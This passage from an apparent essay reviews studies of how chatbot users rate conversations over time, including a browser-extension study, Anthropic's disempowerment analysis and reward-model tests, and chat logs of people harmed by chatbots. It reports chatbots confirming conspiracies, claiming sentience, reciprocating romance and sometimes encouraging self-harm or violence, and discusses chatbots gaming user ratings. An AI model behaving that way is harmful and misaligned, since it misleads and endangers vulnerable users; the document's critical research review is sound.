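Researchers also have to decide how much to remind users of. Users who are shown nothing rate what they remember, while those who are shown the conversation again reread it knowing what happened next. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that makes chatbot users more aware of risks, reminded people of their ratings instead. Its follow-up survey told each participant whether their trust in chatbots had risen, fallen or stayed the same between the first and second week, and asked what they had been thinking of. Such a reminder makes it easier for people to explain a change of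 mind, but it may also tempt them to invent a reason.

### Eight people and a browser extension

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used a conversation's topic to trigger a request for ratings. Their browser extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, or into none. If the conversation fits a topic, a pop-up asks the user to rate it on five-point scales for usefulness, clarity, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness.

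BITE then monitors the user's Gmail account for an email on the same topic that resembles the conversation. It measures resemblance by dividing the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. If the result is above 0.5, the extension treats the email as a sign that the user has acted. It shows the original prompt and reply again with a summary of related activity since, and asks whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate it differently. On average, the second rating came 44 hours after the first.

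This works best for something like a holiday, where a booking confirmation shows that the user has acted. But the confirmation arrives before the holiday, so the user still can't say whether the hotel was any good. Ruth's case would be harder. If she had emailed the chatbot's draft to her sister, BITE might have detected the resemblance at once and asked her about it before her sister had read it. Ruth changed her mind because of her sister's silence, which produces no email for BITE to detect. The model that BITE uses to sort conversations by topic also makes mistakes. In a test on 200 everyday conversations, it chose the right category 77% of the time.

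Eight adults, most of them students, used the extension for two weeks. All used chatbots at least several times a week. They rated 182 conversations, of which 69% were about homework and few were about relationships. They rated only 71 a second time, presumably because no matching email appeared for the other 111 or the participant ignored the prompt.

| Quality rated | Change from first to second rating | p-value |
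|---|---|---|
| Trust | About 80% of changes downward | 0.045 |
| Clarity | All 29 changes downward | 0.068 |
| Harmlessness | Little change, all in one direction | 0.083 |
| Accuracy | Frequent changes, in both directions | Not significant |
| Relevance | Slightly lower on average, with changes in both directions | Not significant |
| Usefulness | No clear shift | Not significant |

Trust fell by an average of 0.38 between the first rating and the second. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report this as +0.38 because they subtracted the second rating from the first, and one version of their paper wrongly describes the changes in trust as increases. Users also seem to have judged the replies slightly less harmful the second time, because the pop-up asked how *harmless* a reply was and, by the same subtraction, the second ratings were higher. The same version of the paper reports that users came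 to see the replies as more harmful. In either case, the shift in perceived harm was small and could easily be due to chance.

The fall in trust could also be due to chance. A p-value of 0.045 means a shift at least this large would occur 4.5% of the time if nothing had really changed. But the researchers tested several qualities and do not mention correcting for this. With six independent tests and no real changes, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.008. None of the results comes close to that threshold.

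The 71 pairs of ratings also come from only eight people, so one person who always grows more critical on a second look can account for many of them. The analysis seems to have allowed for this, because 29 changes in the same direction would have given a p-value far smaller than 0.068 if it had treated each pair as a separate case. The usual approximation gives 0.068 when only four people shift, all in the same direction, so half of the participants may not have changed their view of clarity. A sample of eight is enough to show that users sometimes revise a rating within days, but too small to show how often this happens in general or whether later ratings tend to be lower.

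The reasons that participants gave are more informative than the averages. One said that what you do with the time matters, as well as how much time has passed. Some participants ran code that a chatbot had written, or cooked from its recipe, and saw the result. An estate agent had been certain about a policy because she had read about it in a chatbot's reply. After the people she was emailing answered, she checked another source and found that the policy had been repealed. A teaching assistant read several papers after discussing a project with the chatbot, and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Others reconsidered old advice because a Slack message or a related conversation reminded them of it.

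Taking part in the study may have made people more critical. They filled in a diary every day and could earn up to $100, including bonuses for regular check-ins and substantive written answers. Ordinary users have less reason to go back over what a chatbot told them.

### Regret about what users told the chatbot

In their five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they regretted sharing personal information, but not whether they regretted following the advice. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire the user had filled in, and a third received no information about the user. After the last session, participants rated how far they agreed that sharing information had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again.

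Users of the personalised versions did not report detectably more regret than the others. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations for the version with summaries and 0.13 for the version with the questionnaire. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.30, so it could have missed a smaller one. The comparison also can't show whether regret was common, because equally high regret in all three groups would produce the same result.

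The timing probably matters more. People usually regret telling a secret after something happens, such as a partner reading the chat or a company leaking it. These participants answered straight after their fifth conversation, before much of this could happen. They may also not have realised how much they had disclosed. Their messages included more personal details over the five days, and the increase was fastest with the chatbot that had summaries of earlier sessions. Yet users of that version did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other users did.

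The regret scores also cover only those who finished. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the researchers analysed 992. One of those who dropped out asked the researchers to delete their data. That request, which the scores could not include, may have been the clearest expression of regret in the trial.

### Who is still there after a year

*Living with AI Companions*, the survey of Character.AI users, lost almost two thirds of its 1,182 participants before its second round, mainly because about 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website used to recruit them. The researchers could not contact those people. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 who remained took part again.

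Few people refused, but those who returned differed from those who did not. The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being. The heaviest users, who are probably of most interest to research on harm, were the most likely to be missing. A company could reach its own users more easily than these researchers could, but it would still lose people who delete the app, some of them because it hurt them. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 who returned had stopped using the service.

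The survey asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, how lonely they felt and whether others supported them, rather than asking them to rate old conversations. Such questions can reveal harm that users don't attribute to the chatbot. Colin would still say the chatbot was the only one who took him seriously, but he might also say he was lonely and nobody supported him.

A decline in well-being has many possible causes, so it is hard to attribute to chatbot use. In the study, how heavily people used chatbots at the start had no detectable direct link with their well-being a year later. There was only a very small indirect association, through continued use, with well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower for people whose initial use was one standard deviation higher.

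Users' views of the chatbot also changed. Among the 331 people still using one, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Someone who has come to see a chatbot as a friend may judge an old conversation with it by a different standard than they did at the time.

### Judging advice by how it turned out

Even if a company solved all these practical problems and got a second rating from every user, it would still have to decide whether the second rating was better than the first. The user knows more by then, which is a reason to prefer the second rating, but psychologists have found that people often misuse what they have learned.

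In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died, and rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the risk was 8% in both versions.

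Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*. Across the matched cases, students gave the higher rating to the successful version 44% of the time and to the failed version 9% of the time. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias anyway. In a later experiment with monetary gambles, people even rated a choice more highly when the rejected option would have paid badly.

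Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 adults, who each saw only one version. Ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, but this group was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

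These participants were judging strangers. People who have to live with the outcome may be more biased, or less biased because they remember what they knew at the time. Baron and Hershey note that the judge and the decision-maker can be the same person at different times, as Ruth is when somebody asks her about the draft again.

Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which outcomes are still legitimate evidence. The first is when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result suggests that there were warning signs. This applies only weakly to chatbots, since the transcript usually records what the user told the chatbot. The second is when similar decisions recur. Ruth's outcome alone tells us little, but a developer who follows up a thousand people in her position learns how often an angry message ends a relationship. If 600 of them lost touch with the person they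 wrote to, compared with 200 of a similar thousand whom the chatbot had advised to wait, the angry drafts were bad advice.

### What people remember of an experience

Users who aren't shown the conversation again also have to rate it from memory, which is selective. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman compared patients' ratings of their pain every 60 seconds during the procedure with their later judgement of the total pain. The procedure's length made no difference to the pain they remembered, which depended mainly on the worst moment and on how the procedure ended. This pattern is known as the *peak-end rule*.

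Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use this pattern to give patients a better memory of the procedure. They randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have a short, milder interval added at the end. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, even though it lasted longer.

Memories of advice may not work exactly like memories of pain, but if they are at all similar, a user who looks back on a conversation of forty replies will mostly rate one or two striking replies and the goodbye. A chatbot trained on such ratings could improve its score by ending every conversation pleasantly, whatever it had said before. For slow harms, the bigger problem is that people give little weight to how long an experience lasted. Somebody who has spent 300 evenings with a companion chatbot instead of with friends may judge it by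 a few memorable evenings and the most recent one. BITE can show a user one exchange again, but users are unlikely to reread a year of conversations.

### A programme that its participants remembered as helpful

People can also remember something as helpful when it left them worse off as a group. In the late 1930s, a programme to prevent delinquency enrolled 506 boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Half of them, chosen at random within matched pairs, received counselling and other services for several years. In the 1970s, the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the 506, by then in their forties. Many of those who had received the services said the programme had helped them.

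According to Northeastern University, where the study's current director works, the treated men were significantly more likely than the untreated men to have committed two or more crimes, to suffer from alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure and heart trouble, and to have died before 35. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance may explain some of these differences, but there was no sign of the benefit the men remembered.

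The men may have been partly right, since a counsellor could have been kind to a boy or helped him in ways that nobody measured. But none of them could know how his life would have gone without the programme. Chatbot users face the same limit, as the hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial showed.

Earlier follow-ups of the same programme, in 1948 and 1956, had found no difference in criminal behaviour between the groups. If a counselling programme can appear harmless for so long, a developer can't conclude much about slow harms from a follow-up after 44 hours, five days or even a year.

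### When a changed rating is a correction

Suppose Ruth changes her thumbs-up to a thumbs-down after a week. She may have learned a new fact, her memory of the conversation may have shifted, or she may care about different things now. A label that records only the thumbs-down doesn't show which of these reasons applied, and they don't deserve equal weight.

Suppose Ruth learns that her sister has been visiting their father every weekend. The draft accused her sister of years of selfishness, and Ruth would have rejected it that evening if she had known about the visits. Her second rating therefore corrects her first. The estate agent who found out that her policy had been repealed also corrected her first rating, since the chatbot's reply was already wrong when she read it. The sister's silence is also a new fact, but it is weaker evidence about the draft because it depends partly on the sister's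 mood that day. A developer should treat it as one observation among many and expect Ruth to give it too much weight.

A rating based on a distorted memory should not count at all. If Ruth now recalls asking for a calm message, when she asked for one that would finally make her sister listen, she is rating a conversation that never took place. For a short exchange, researchers can prevent this fairly easily by showing people the text before asking them to rate it, as BITE does. But rereading doesn't remove outcome bias, because Ruth can't forget how her sister reacted.

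It is often hard to tell which of these reasons applies. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their participants had become better judges, changed their expectations, or been misled by hindsight. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, as *Safety Nudges* did, though people are not always right about why they changed their minds. Some users give the reason unprompted when they return to the chatbot to say what went wrong. Researchers can also control what people learn, for instance by having them rate a chatbot in a simulated shop before and after they find out how a purchase turned out.

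Changed values are the hardest case. After a week, Ruth may have learned nothing new and remember everything accurately, but care more about her sister than about winning the argument. Neither of her ratings then rests on a factual mistake. A decent reason to prefer the later one is that anger passes and most people would rather live by the priorities they have when calm. But later judgements aren't always calmer or freer. A woman who used a chatbot to plan how to leave a controlling partner might regret the conversation a week later because he has talked her into staying.

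The chatbot itself can also change the user's values. Colin now cares less about a friend who doubted him, partly because the chatbot told him to trust his instincts. If his gratitude counted as confirmation that the conversation was harmless, training would reward the chatbot for changing users so that they approve of it. One possible rule is to count a change of values only if the user would still endorse it after understanding how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues propose a similar standard, reflective endorsement, for decisions about sharing personal information. Ruth could probably meet that standard. Colin would insist that he had met it too, so someone else would have to decide whether he had.

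## Logs of deployed chatbots: approval, regret and signs of harm

Researchers who want a second rating have to find users again and persuade them to answer. Chatbot companies already have records of what users typed, which conversations they rated and, occasionally, what they wrote when they came back to complain. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's records to compare a classifier's assessments of harm potential with users' thumbs-ups. They found that users rated conversations with more harm potential more favourably than average. The finding is based on more than half a million ratings, but it partly follows from how the rubric defines harm.

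### False beliefs, borrowed values and scripted actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *disempowered* in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might lead them to put economic needs first, although they care more about conservation. Or it might draft them a public comment that misstates their position.

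The classifier graded the potential for each of these outcomes:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for instance by endorsing a conspiracy theory or announcing what an absent person secretly feels.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when users let the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether somebody is a good person.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when they hand over decisions or messages that ought to express their own values, such as the wording of a breakup.

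Losing a skill doesn't count as harm by itself. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go.

This standard differs from a clinician's because it depends entirely on the user's own values. A clinician might object to Ruth's message because it inflamed a family dispute. Under this definition, the message disempowered her only if it was untrue to what she believed or cared about. If she had been vindictive and had an accurate view of her sister, the same message would not have counted as disempowering, regardless of her sister's feelings.

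### Grading 1.5 million conversations

The main sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 110,233 of them (about 7%) on to the larger Claude Opus 4.5 for grading. It discarded irrelevant conversations. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower such users. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read these transcripts. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

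The severe rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, and the other rates follow from figures in the paper.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 5,600 |

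Action distortion has the lowest rate of severe potential but the highest rate when moderate cases are included, so which problem is most common depends on the severity threshold. At the observed rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily with severe potential for reality distortion. The potential for distortion was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

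The summaries describe users much like Colin. In one group of conversations, Claude told people that glitches and coincidences proved a plot against them, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In the reality distortion cases, it mostly agreed with what users already suspected and rarely made things up. In the action distortion cases, it often wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and came back for the next message.

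The last column of the table is harder to interpret because each row has its own test. Reality distortion counts as having happened if the user says they are now convinced of something false or have acted on it. For action distortion, the user must have acted because of Claude and then expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that the action wasn't really theirs. For value judgement distortion, they must have adopted a value from Claude and later disowned it. About one in ten conversations with at least moderate reality distortion potential met the test, compared with one in fifty for action distortion. People announce a new conviction more readily than they admit a mistake, so this difference doesn't show that beliefs are easier to distort than actions.

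These tests could also have missed Ruth's case. If she had returned to the same conversation to say that she had lost her sister because of the message, the classifier would have checked for regret only if her complaint had raised the grade from mild to moderate.

### How far the grades can be trusted

To validate the classifier, one person graded 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales measured the kinds of potential described above, and the other four measured circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same grade as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%.

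The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because there are only four levels and a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". An error of one level can also matter a great deal, because the comparison with users' ratings separates "moderate" from "mild". There was only one human grader, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

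In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku's screening discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have graded as having moderate or severe potential. False alarms, in contrast, raise the measured rates. A commenter under *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum copy of Anthropic's summary, suggested that false alarms might outnumber true severe cases because the severe rates are so low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

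### What users approved of

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time but keeps rated ones for longer. For the comparison with users' approval, the researchers therefore drew a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-ups made up 79.8% of the ratings.

For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-ups than average. Approval was well below average where the classifier found signs that a value judgement or action had actually been distorted, but above average where it found that users had adopted false beliefs.

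The study does not follow anyone from approval to regret, although its users seem to resemble Ruth, who regretted her message, and Colin, who stayed grateful. The classifier read only the part of each conversation before the message the user rated. Ruth tapped the thumbs-up as soon as she saw the draft, so she would count as a satisfied user whatever she typed a week later. To count as regretful, a user had to act on Claude's advice, return to the same conversation, express regret and only then give a rating. In effect, the study compares ratings that some users gave immediately with ratings that others gave in hindsight.

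The low approval among regretful users is also nearly true by definition. Users are included in this group because they expressed regret or resentment about what Claude led them to do, and people who have just done that will tend to click the thumbs-down. Anthropic's summary says that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they "appear to have taken actions based on the outputs". The study doesn't support this, because the group leaves out anyone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result. A fairer test would look at the ratings from everyone who reported sending a message that Claude had drafted, whether or not they regretted it.

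The high approval among users with false beliefs has the opposite problem. The rubric's examples of an adopted false belief include thanking the chatbot for opening one's eyes, and a person who says this is likely to click the thumbs-up. Someone who adopted a false belief but found the conversation tedious would seldom meet the rubric. The sharp difference between the classifier's labels and the users' ratings of these conversations is still worth knowing.

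A milder version of the problem affects the main result. In grading potential, the rubric counts objections from the user as a sign that they are still thinking for themselves, and a conversation usually gets the severe grade for reality distortion only if the user hardly objects. Users who object are probably also more likely to give a thumbs-down, so some of the extra approval may arise because the rubric gives lower grades to conversations with dissatisfied users.

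### Other reasons for the extra approval

Timing could also contribute. Thumbs-ups made up 73% to 76% of ratings in the last three months of 2024 and 81% to 84% from June 2025 onwards. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common over this period, especially after May 2025. If their share doubled in June 2025 and users in every month liked them as much as other conversations, their approval rate would still be about 0.9 percentage points above the overall average, because more of them would come from months with high approval. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern of approval across subject areas, but they don't mention a similar check by month.

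The researchers don't know why such conversations became more common. One possibility is that as Claude improved, fewer people clicked the thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in it. The researchers also report that some subjects became more popular in the same months that harm potential within them rose, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. This adds little, because any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

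Conversation length could matter too. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Long conversations give the classifier more chances to find something worrying, and they also tend to involve users who are enjoying them, since people who dislike a chatbot's replies seldom stay that long.

Ratings come only from users who choose to give them. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shares the full conversation with Anthropic, so someone who has confessed to an affair may prefer not to click either. The logs also can't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. The randomised experiments on sycophancy do make that comparison, and in them users rated agreeable replies more highly.

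It remains unclear how much more users like a conversation *because* it could mislead them. But their ratings show no sign that they notice the potential for harm and dislike it. This weaker conclusion, which Sharma and colleagues also draw, is better supported. A developer who relied on thumbs-downs to find potentially harmful conversations would miss most of them.

### An approval rate for a category without a confirmed case

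The researchers give an approval rate for users who disowned a value judgement they had taken from Claude. This rate comes from conversations that users had rated, and the researchers found no such users in the ordinary traffic from December. Problems show up more often in the rated conversations. In August 2025, about 1% of these contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, roughly 20 times the rate in ordinary traffic that December. A user who feels talked into a moral position also has a reason to click the thumbs-down, which would put the conversation into the rated sample.

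Even so, there can't have been many of them. The classifier found none in 1.5 million conversations, so by the statistical rule of three, it would probably flag fewer than 3 in a sample of that size. If they were 20 times as common in the rated sample, that sample would contain about 23 at most. This estimate is rough because the factor of 20 comes from a different kind of distortion.

The bigger worry is that those cases may not have been real. The researchers developed the classifiers for actual harm by adjusting the instructions until the output matched their own view of a few genuine examples from rated conversations. They could not find a genuine example for value judgements, so nobody had confirmed that the classifier could recognise one. The approval rate for this category may therefore be based on a handful of false positives.

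### Whether a reward model picks up the preference

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model directly, using *best-of-N sampling*. A chatbot writes N replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. If the reward model tends to give higher scores to a certain kind of reply, that kind makes up a larger share of the selected replies as N increases.

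The prompts were designed to elicit disempowering replies. Opus wrote 3,600 fictional conversations, each ending with a user asking for something such as a decision or confirmation of a suspicion. The researchers then instructed another model to validate users and tell them what to do, and kept the 360 prompts that most reliably drew disempowering replies from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 ordinary replies to each of the 360, and Opus judged whether each reply was disempowering.

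Picking the reply that the reward model scored highest out of 32 barely changed the share of disempowering replies. To see how far the share could have moved, the researchers also simulated one reward model that always scored such replies lowest and another that always scored them highest. Choosing from 32 replies usually leaves plenty of room for the share to change. If each reply to a prompt independently has a 50% chance of being disempowering, the chance that all 32 are is about 1 in 4 billion.

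This reward model showed no preference for or against disempowering replies, whereas users' thumbs-ups seem to favour them. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the test is weak evidence about a reward model trained on thumbs-ups alone. Opus also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and random errors like these would make any real preference look smaller.

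A different doubt arises from a published example in which a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat something and then go back to the report. The first gives orders, which makes it the disempowering reply by the study's standard, and it scores 0.838. The second adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable, and it scores −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the first reply 73% of the time.

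Many people would give the same rating as the reward model here. Someone tired and hungry loses very little by letting a chatbot decide about lunch, and asking them what feels doable gives them one more decision to make. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and found that feeling they were gaining control over their lives shaped how they used AI. Users can be wrong about gaining control, as someone who can't write to a partner without a script may be. But some conversations that the classifier flagged and users liked probably just helped them, and it's often impossible to tell which from a transcript.

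### Chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them

The Anthropic study covers a huge number of conversations but contains very little about what happened to the users. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead selected users by outcome, collecting the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot or whose relatives had reported it. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists had investigated several of the cases and confirmed the events described in the logs.

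The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and nearly a third of the messages are in one participant's log. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one participant came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot, and one participant died by suicide.

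The research team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 *codes*. Each code describes something a user or chatbot might do in a single message, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted the message, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

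By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, though the paper also gives the figure as more than 80%. All 19 participants expressed friendship or love for the chatbot and treated it as sentient.

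The chatbots often returned users' romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic exchanges may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to send romantic messages.

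The most serious findings concern users in crisis. In response to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. They did worse with 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 17% of cases and encouraging it in a third. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement instead.) The samples are small, and several messages may come from the same person, but a clinician would probably not need more data to call the replies that encouraged self-harm or violence harmful.

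The participants didn't rate individual replies, so the study can't directly compare immediate with retrospective ratings. But people rarely keep up a conversation for thousands of messages if they dislike it, and many of these participants told the chatbot how much it meant to them. At least some later saw the same conversations as harmful, so they resembled Colin at the time but later judged the conversations more as Ruth did. People who become deluded can still regret their conversations, although the delusion may delay that regret for months.

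### How well people and Gemini agreed on the codes

To check Gemini's labels, Moore and colleagues took 20 messages for each code, 10 that Gemini had flagged and 10 chosen at random, for a total of 560. Three members of the research team judged each message without seeing Gemini's label. Their agreement with each other was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. Gemini's agreement with the majority of the three was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa.

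The two figures are close but not directly comparable, because a majority vote cancels out some of the raters' individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match than one person's judgement. Gemini would probably have agreed less with any single rater. The researchers had also revised the codes and Gemini's instructions over three rounds by examining where they and Gemini disagreed. Agreement also varied widely between codes. For the code covering chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities, the kappa between Gemini and the human majority was only 0.08.

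Gemini's mistakes were mostly false alarms. Judged against the human majority, it caught 96% of the matches across the whole test, but 39% of the messages it flagged were not matches. The random messages are the best guide to how common the codes are, and Gemini flagged 49 of these 280, while the human majority flagged 25. On average, Gemini may therefore have counted about twice as many matches as people would have, and percentages such as 15.5% for delusional thinking could be considerably too high.

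The figures for suicidal and violent messages are more reliable because two researchers read every message that Gemini flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide and self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. They did not check the unflagged messages in the same way, so they may have missed some.

### What later self-reports leave out

Choosing participants by their later reports meant that they or their families could say whether they had come to harm. In most studies of transcripts, researchers have to guess this. Nineteen cases are enough to prove that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions over thousands of messages, and to show in detail how such a conversation develops. Developers can also use the cases to test new models.

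The sample can't show how common such conversations are, because nobody knows how many people they came from. Every log contains delusions because the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of them.

The study also cannot show which features of a conversation are dangerous, because it has no comparison group. Sycophancy is common throughout these logs, but it may be just as common in the logs of people who used GPT-4o as heavily and came to no harm. To find out what distinguishes the harmful conversations, researchers would need logs from such people, ideally matched for how much they used the chatbot and how well they were beforehand. Even then, any difference might arise because people who are becoming unwell prompt different replies from a chatbot. Moore and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and they say that their codes are not meant to distinguish delusional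 conversations from ordinary ones.

People who still believe what the chatbot told them are probably also scarce in the sample. Colin wouldn't answer a survey about harmful chatbots, because he thinks his helped him. His conversation could enter such a study only if a relative had access to it and sent it in. The logs therefore overrepresent people who recovered enough to recognise the harm, or whose families noticed it. Conversations where neither happened may look different.

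## Rating studies: clinicians compared with lay raters and with each other

Without later reports like those Moore and colleagues relied on, someone has to judge from the transcript alone, and researchers usually treat a clinician's judgement as the right answer. This makes sense if clinicians notice things that lay people miss and largely agree with each other about the same reply. When trained and untrained people have rated the same replies, the trained raters have usually noticed more. But clinicians have disagreed with each other a great deal, especially about replies to people who might be suicidal or psychotic.

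### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a supportive reply can do. *Soothing* comforts the person, for example by calling their feelings understandable. *Reframing* offers another way of looking at what happened. *Endorsing* agrees with the person's view of who is to blame or what others intended, as in "They clearly don't respect you". If Colin wrote that the van frightened him, a chatbot could soothe him by saying that anyone would feel uneasy, reframe by suggesting that a plumber lives nearby, or endorse by agreeing that his neighbours are watching him. It could also do all three in one reply.

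The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies. Soothing the user was almost unrelated to endorsing the user's view (a correlation of 0.04), so a comforting tone doesn't show whether the chatbot has taken the user's side. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the uninstructed ones. The friend replies also endorsed more, by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist replies endorsed less, by 0.10, and reframed more. The friend replies rarely sounded angrier than the therapist replies, and mostly agreed calmly with users' guesses about other people's motives.

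Chi and colleagues point out that endorsing isn't always bad, because someone who has been treated unfairly may benefit from hearing that they were. They did not measure the effects of endorsing on anyone, so it counts at most as harm potential.

### What the lay raters noticed

Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme, whom the researchers call experts, scored 60 of the replies without knowing which version had produced them. Then 94 American adults recruited online scored the same 60 and another 30, and about three of them rated each reply. These adults used a simplified version of the experts' rubric, so they were explicitly looking for endorsement.

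| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Share of behaviours marked by both experts that lay majorities caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Share of behaviours that both experts found absent and lay majorities left unmarked | 59% | 80% | 86% |

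The 60% for endorsing is 18 out of 30 instances of particular behaviours, and one reply can account for up to three instances. With so few, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. That range includes the 67% for reframing, so the study doesn't establish that endorsing is harder for lay people to spot than reframing. The ICC of 0.08 is stronger evidence that endorsing is especially hard for them to judge, because it means that individual lay raters hardly agreed on how much a reply endorsed.

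The experts also struggled with endorsing, reaching a weighted kappa of only 0.40 even though the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement could have been anything from negligible to good. The rubric may have contributed. Raters first say whether a behaviour is present and then grade it from 1 to 4, but for agreement about blame, a grade of 1 means that it is absent. Two experts who both saw none could therefore have recorded different scores.

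The title *What Users Cannot See* also slightly overstates these results. When Chi and colleagues compared the average lay score for endorsing with the average expert score, the kappa was 0.41, about the same as between the two experts. Averaging makes the lay raters look better than they would individually, but they evidently noticed some of what the experts noticed.

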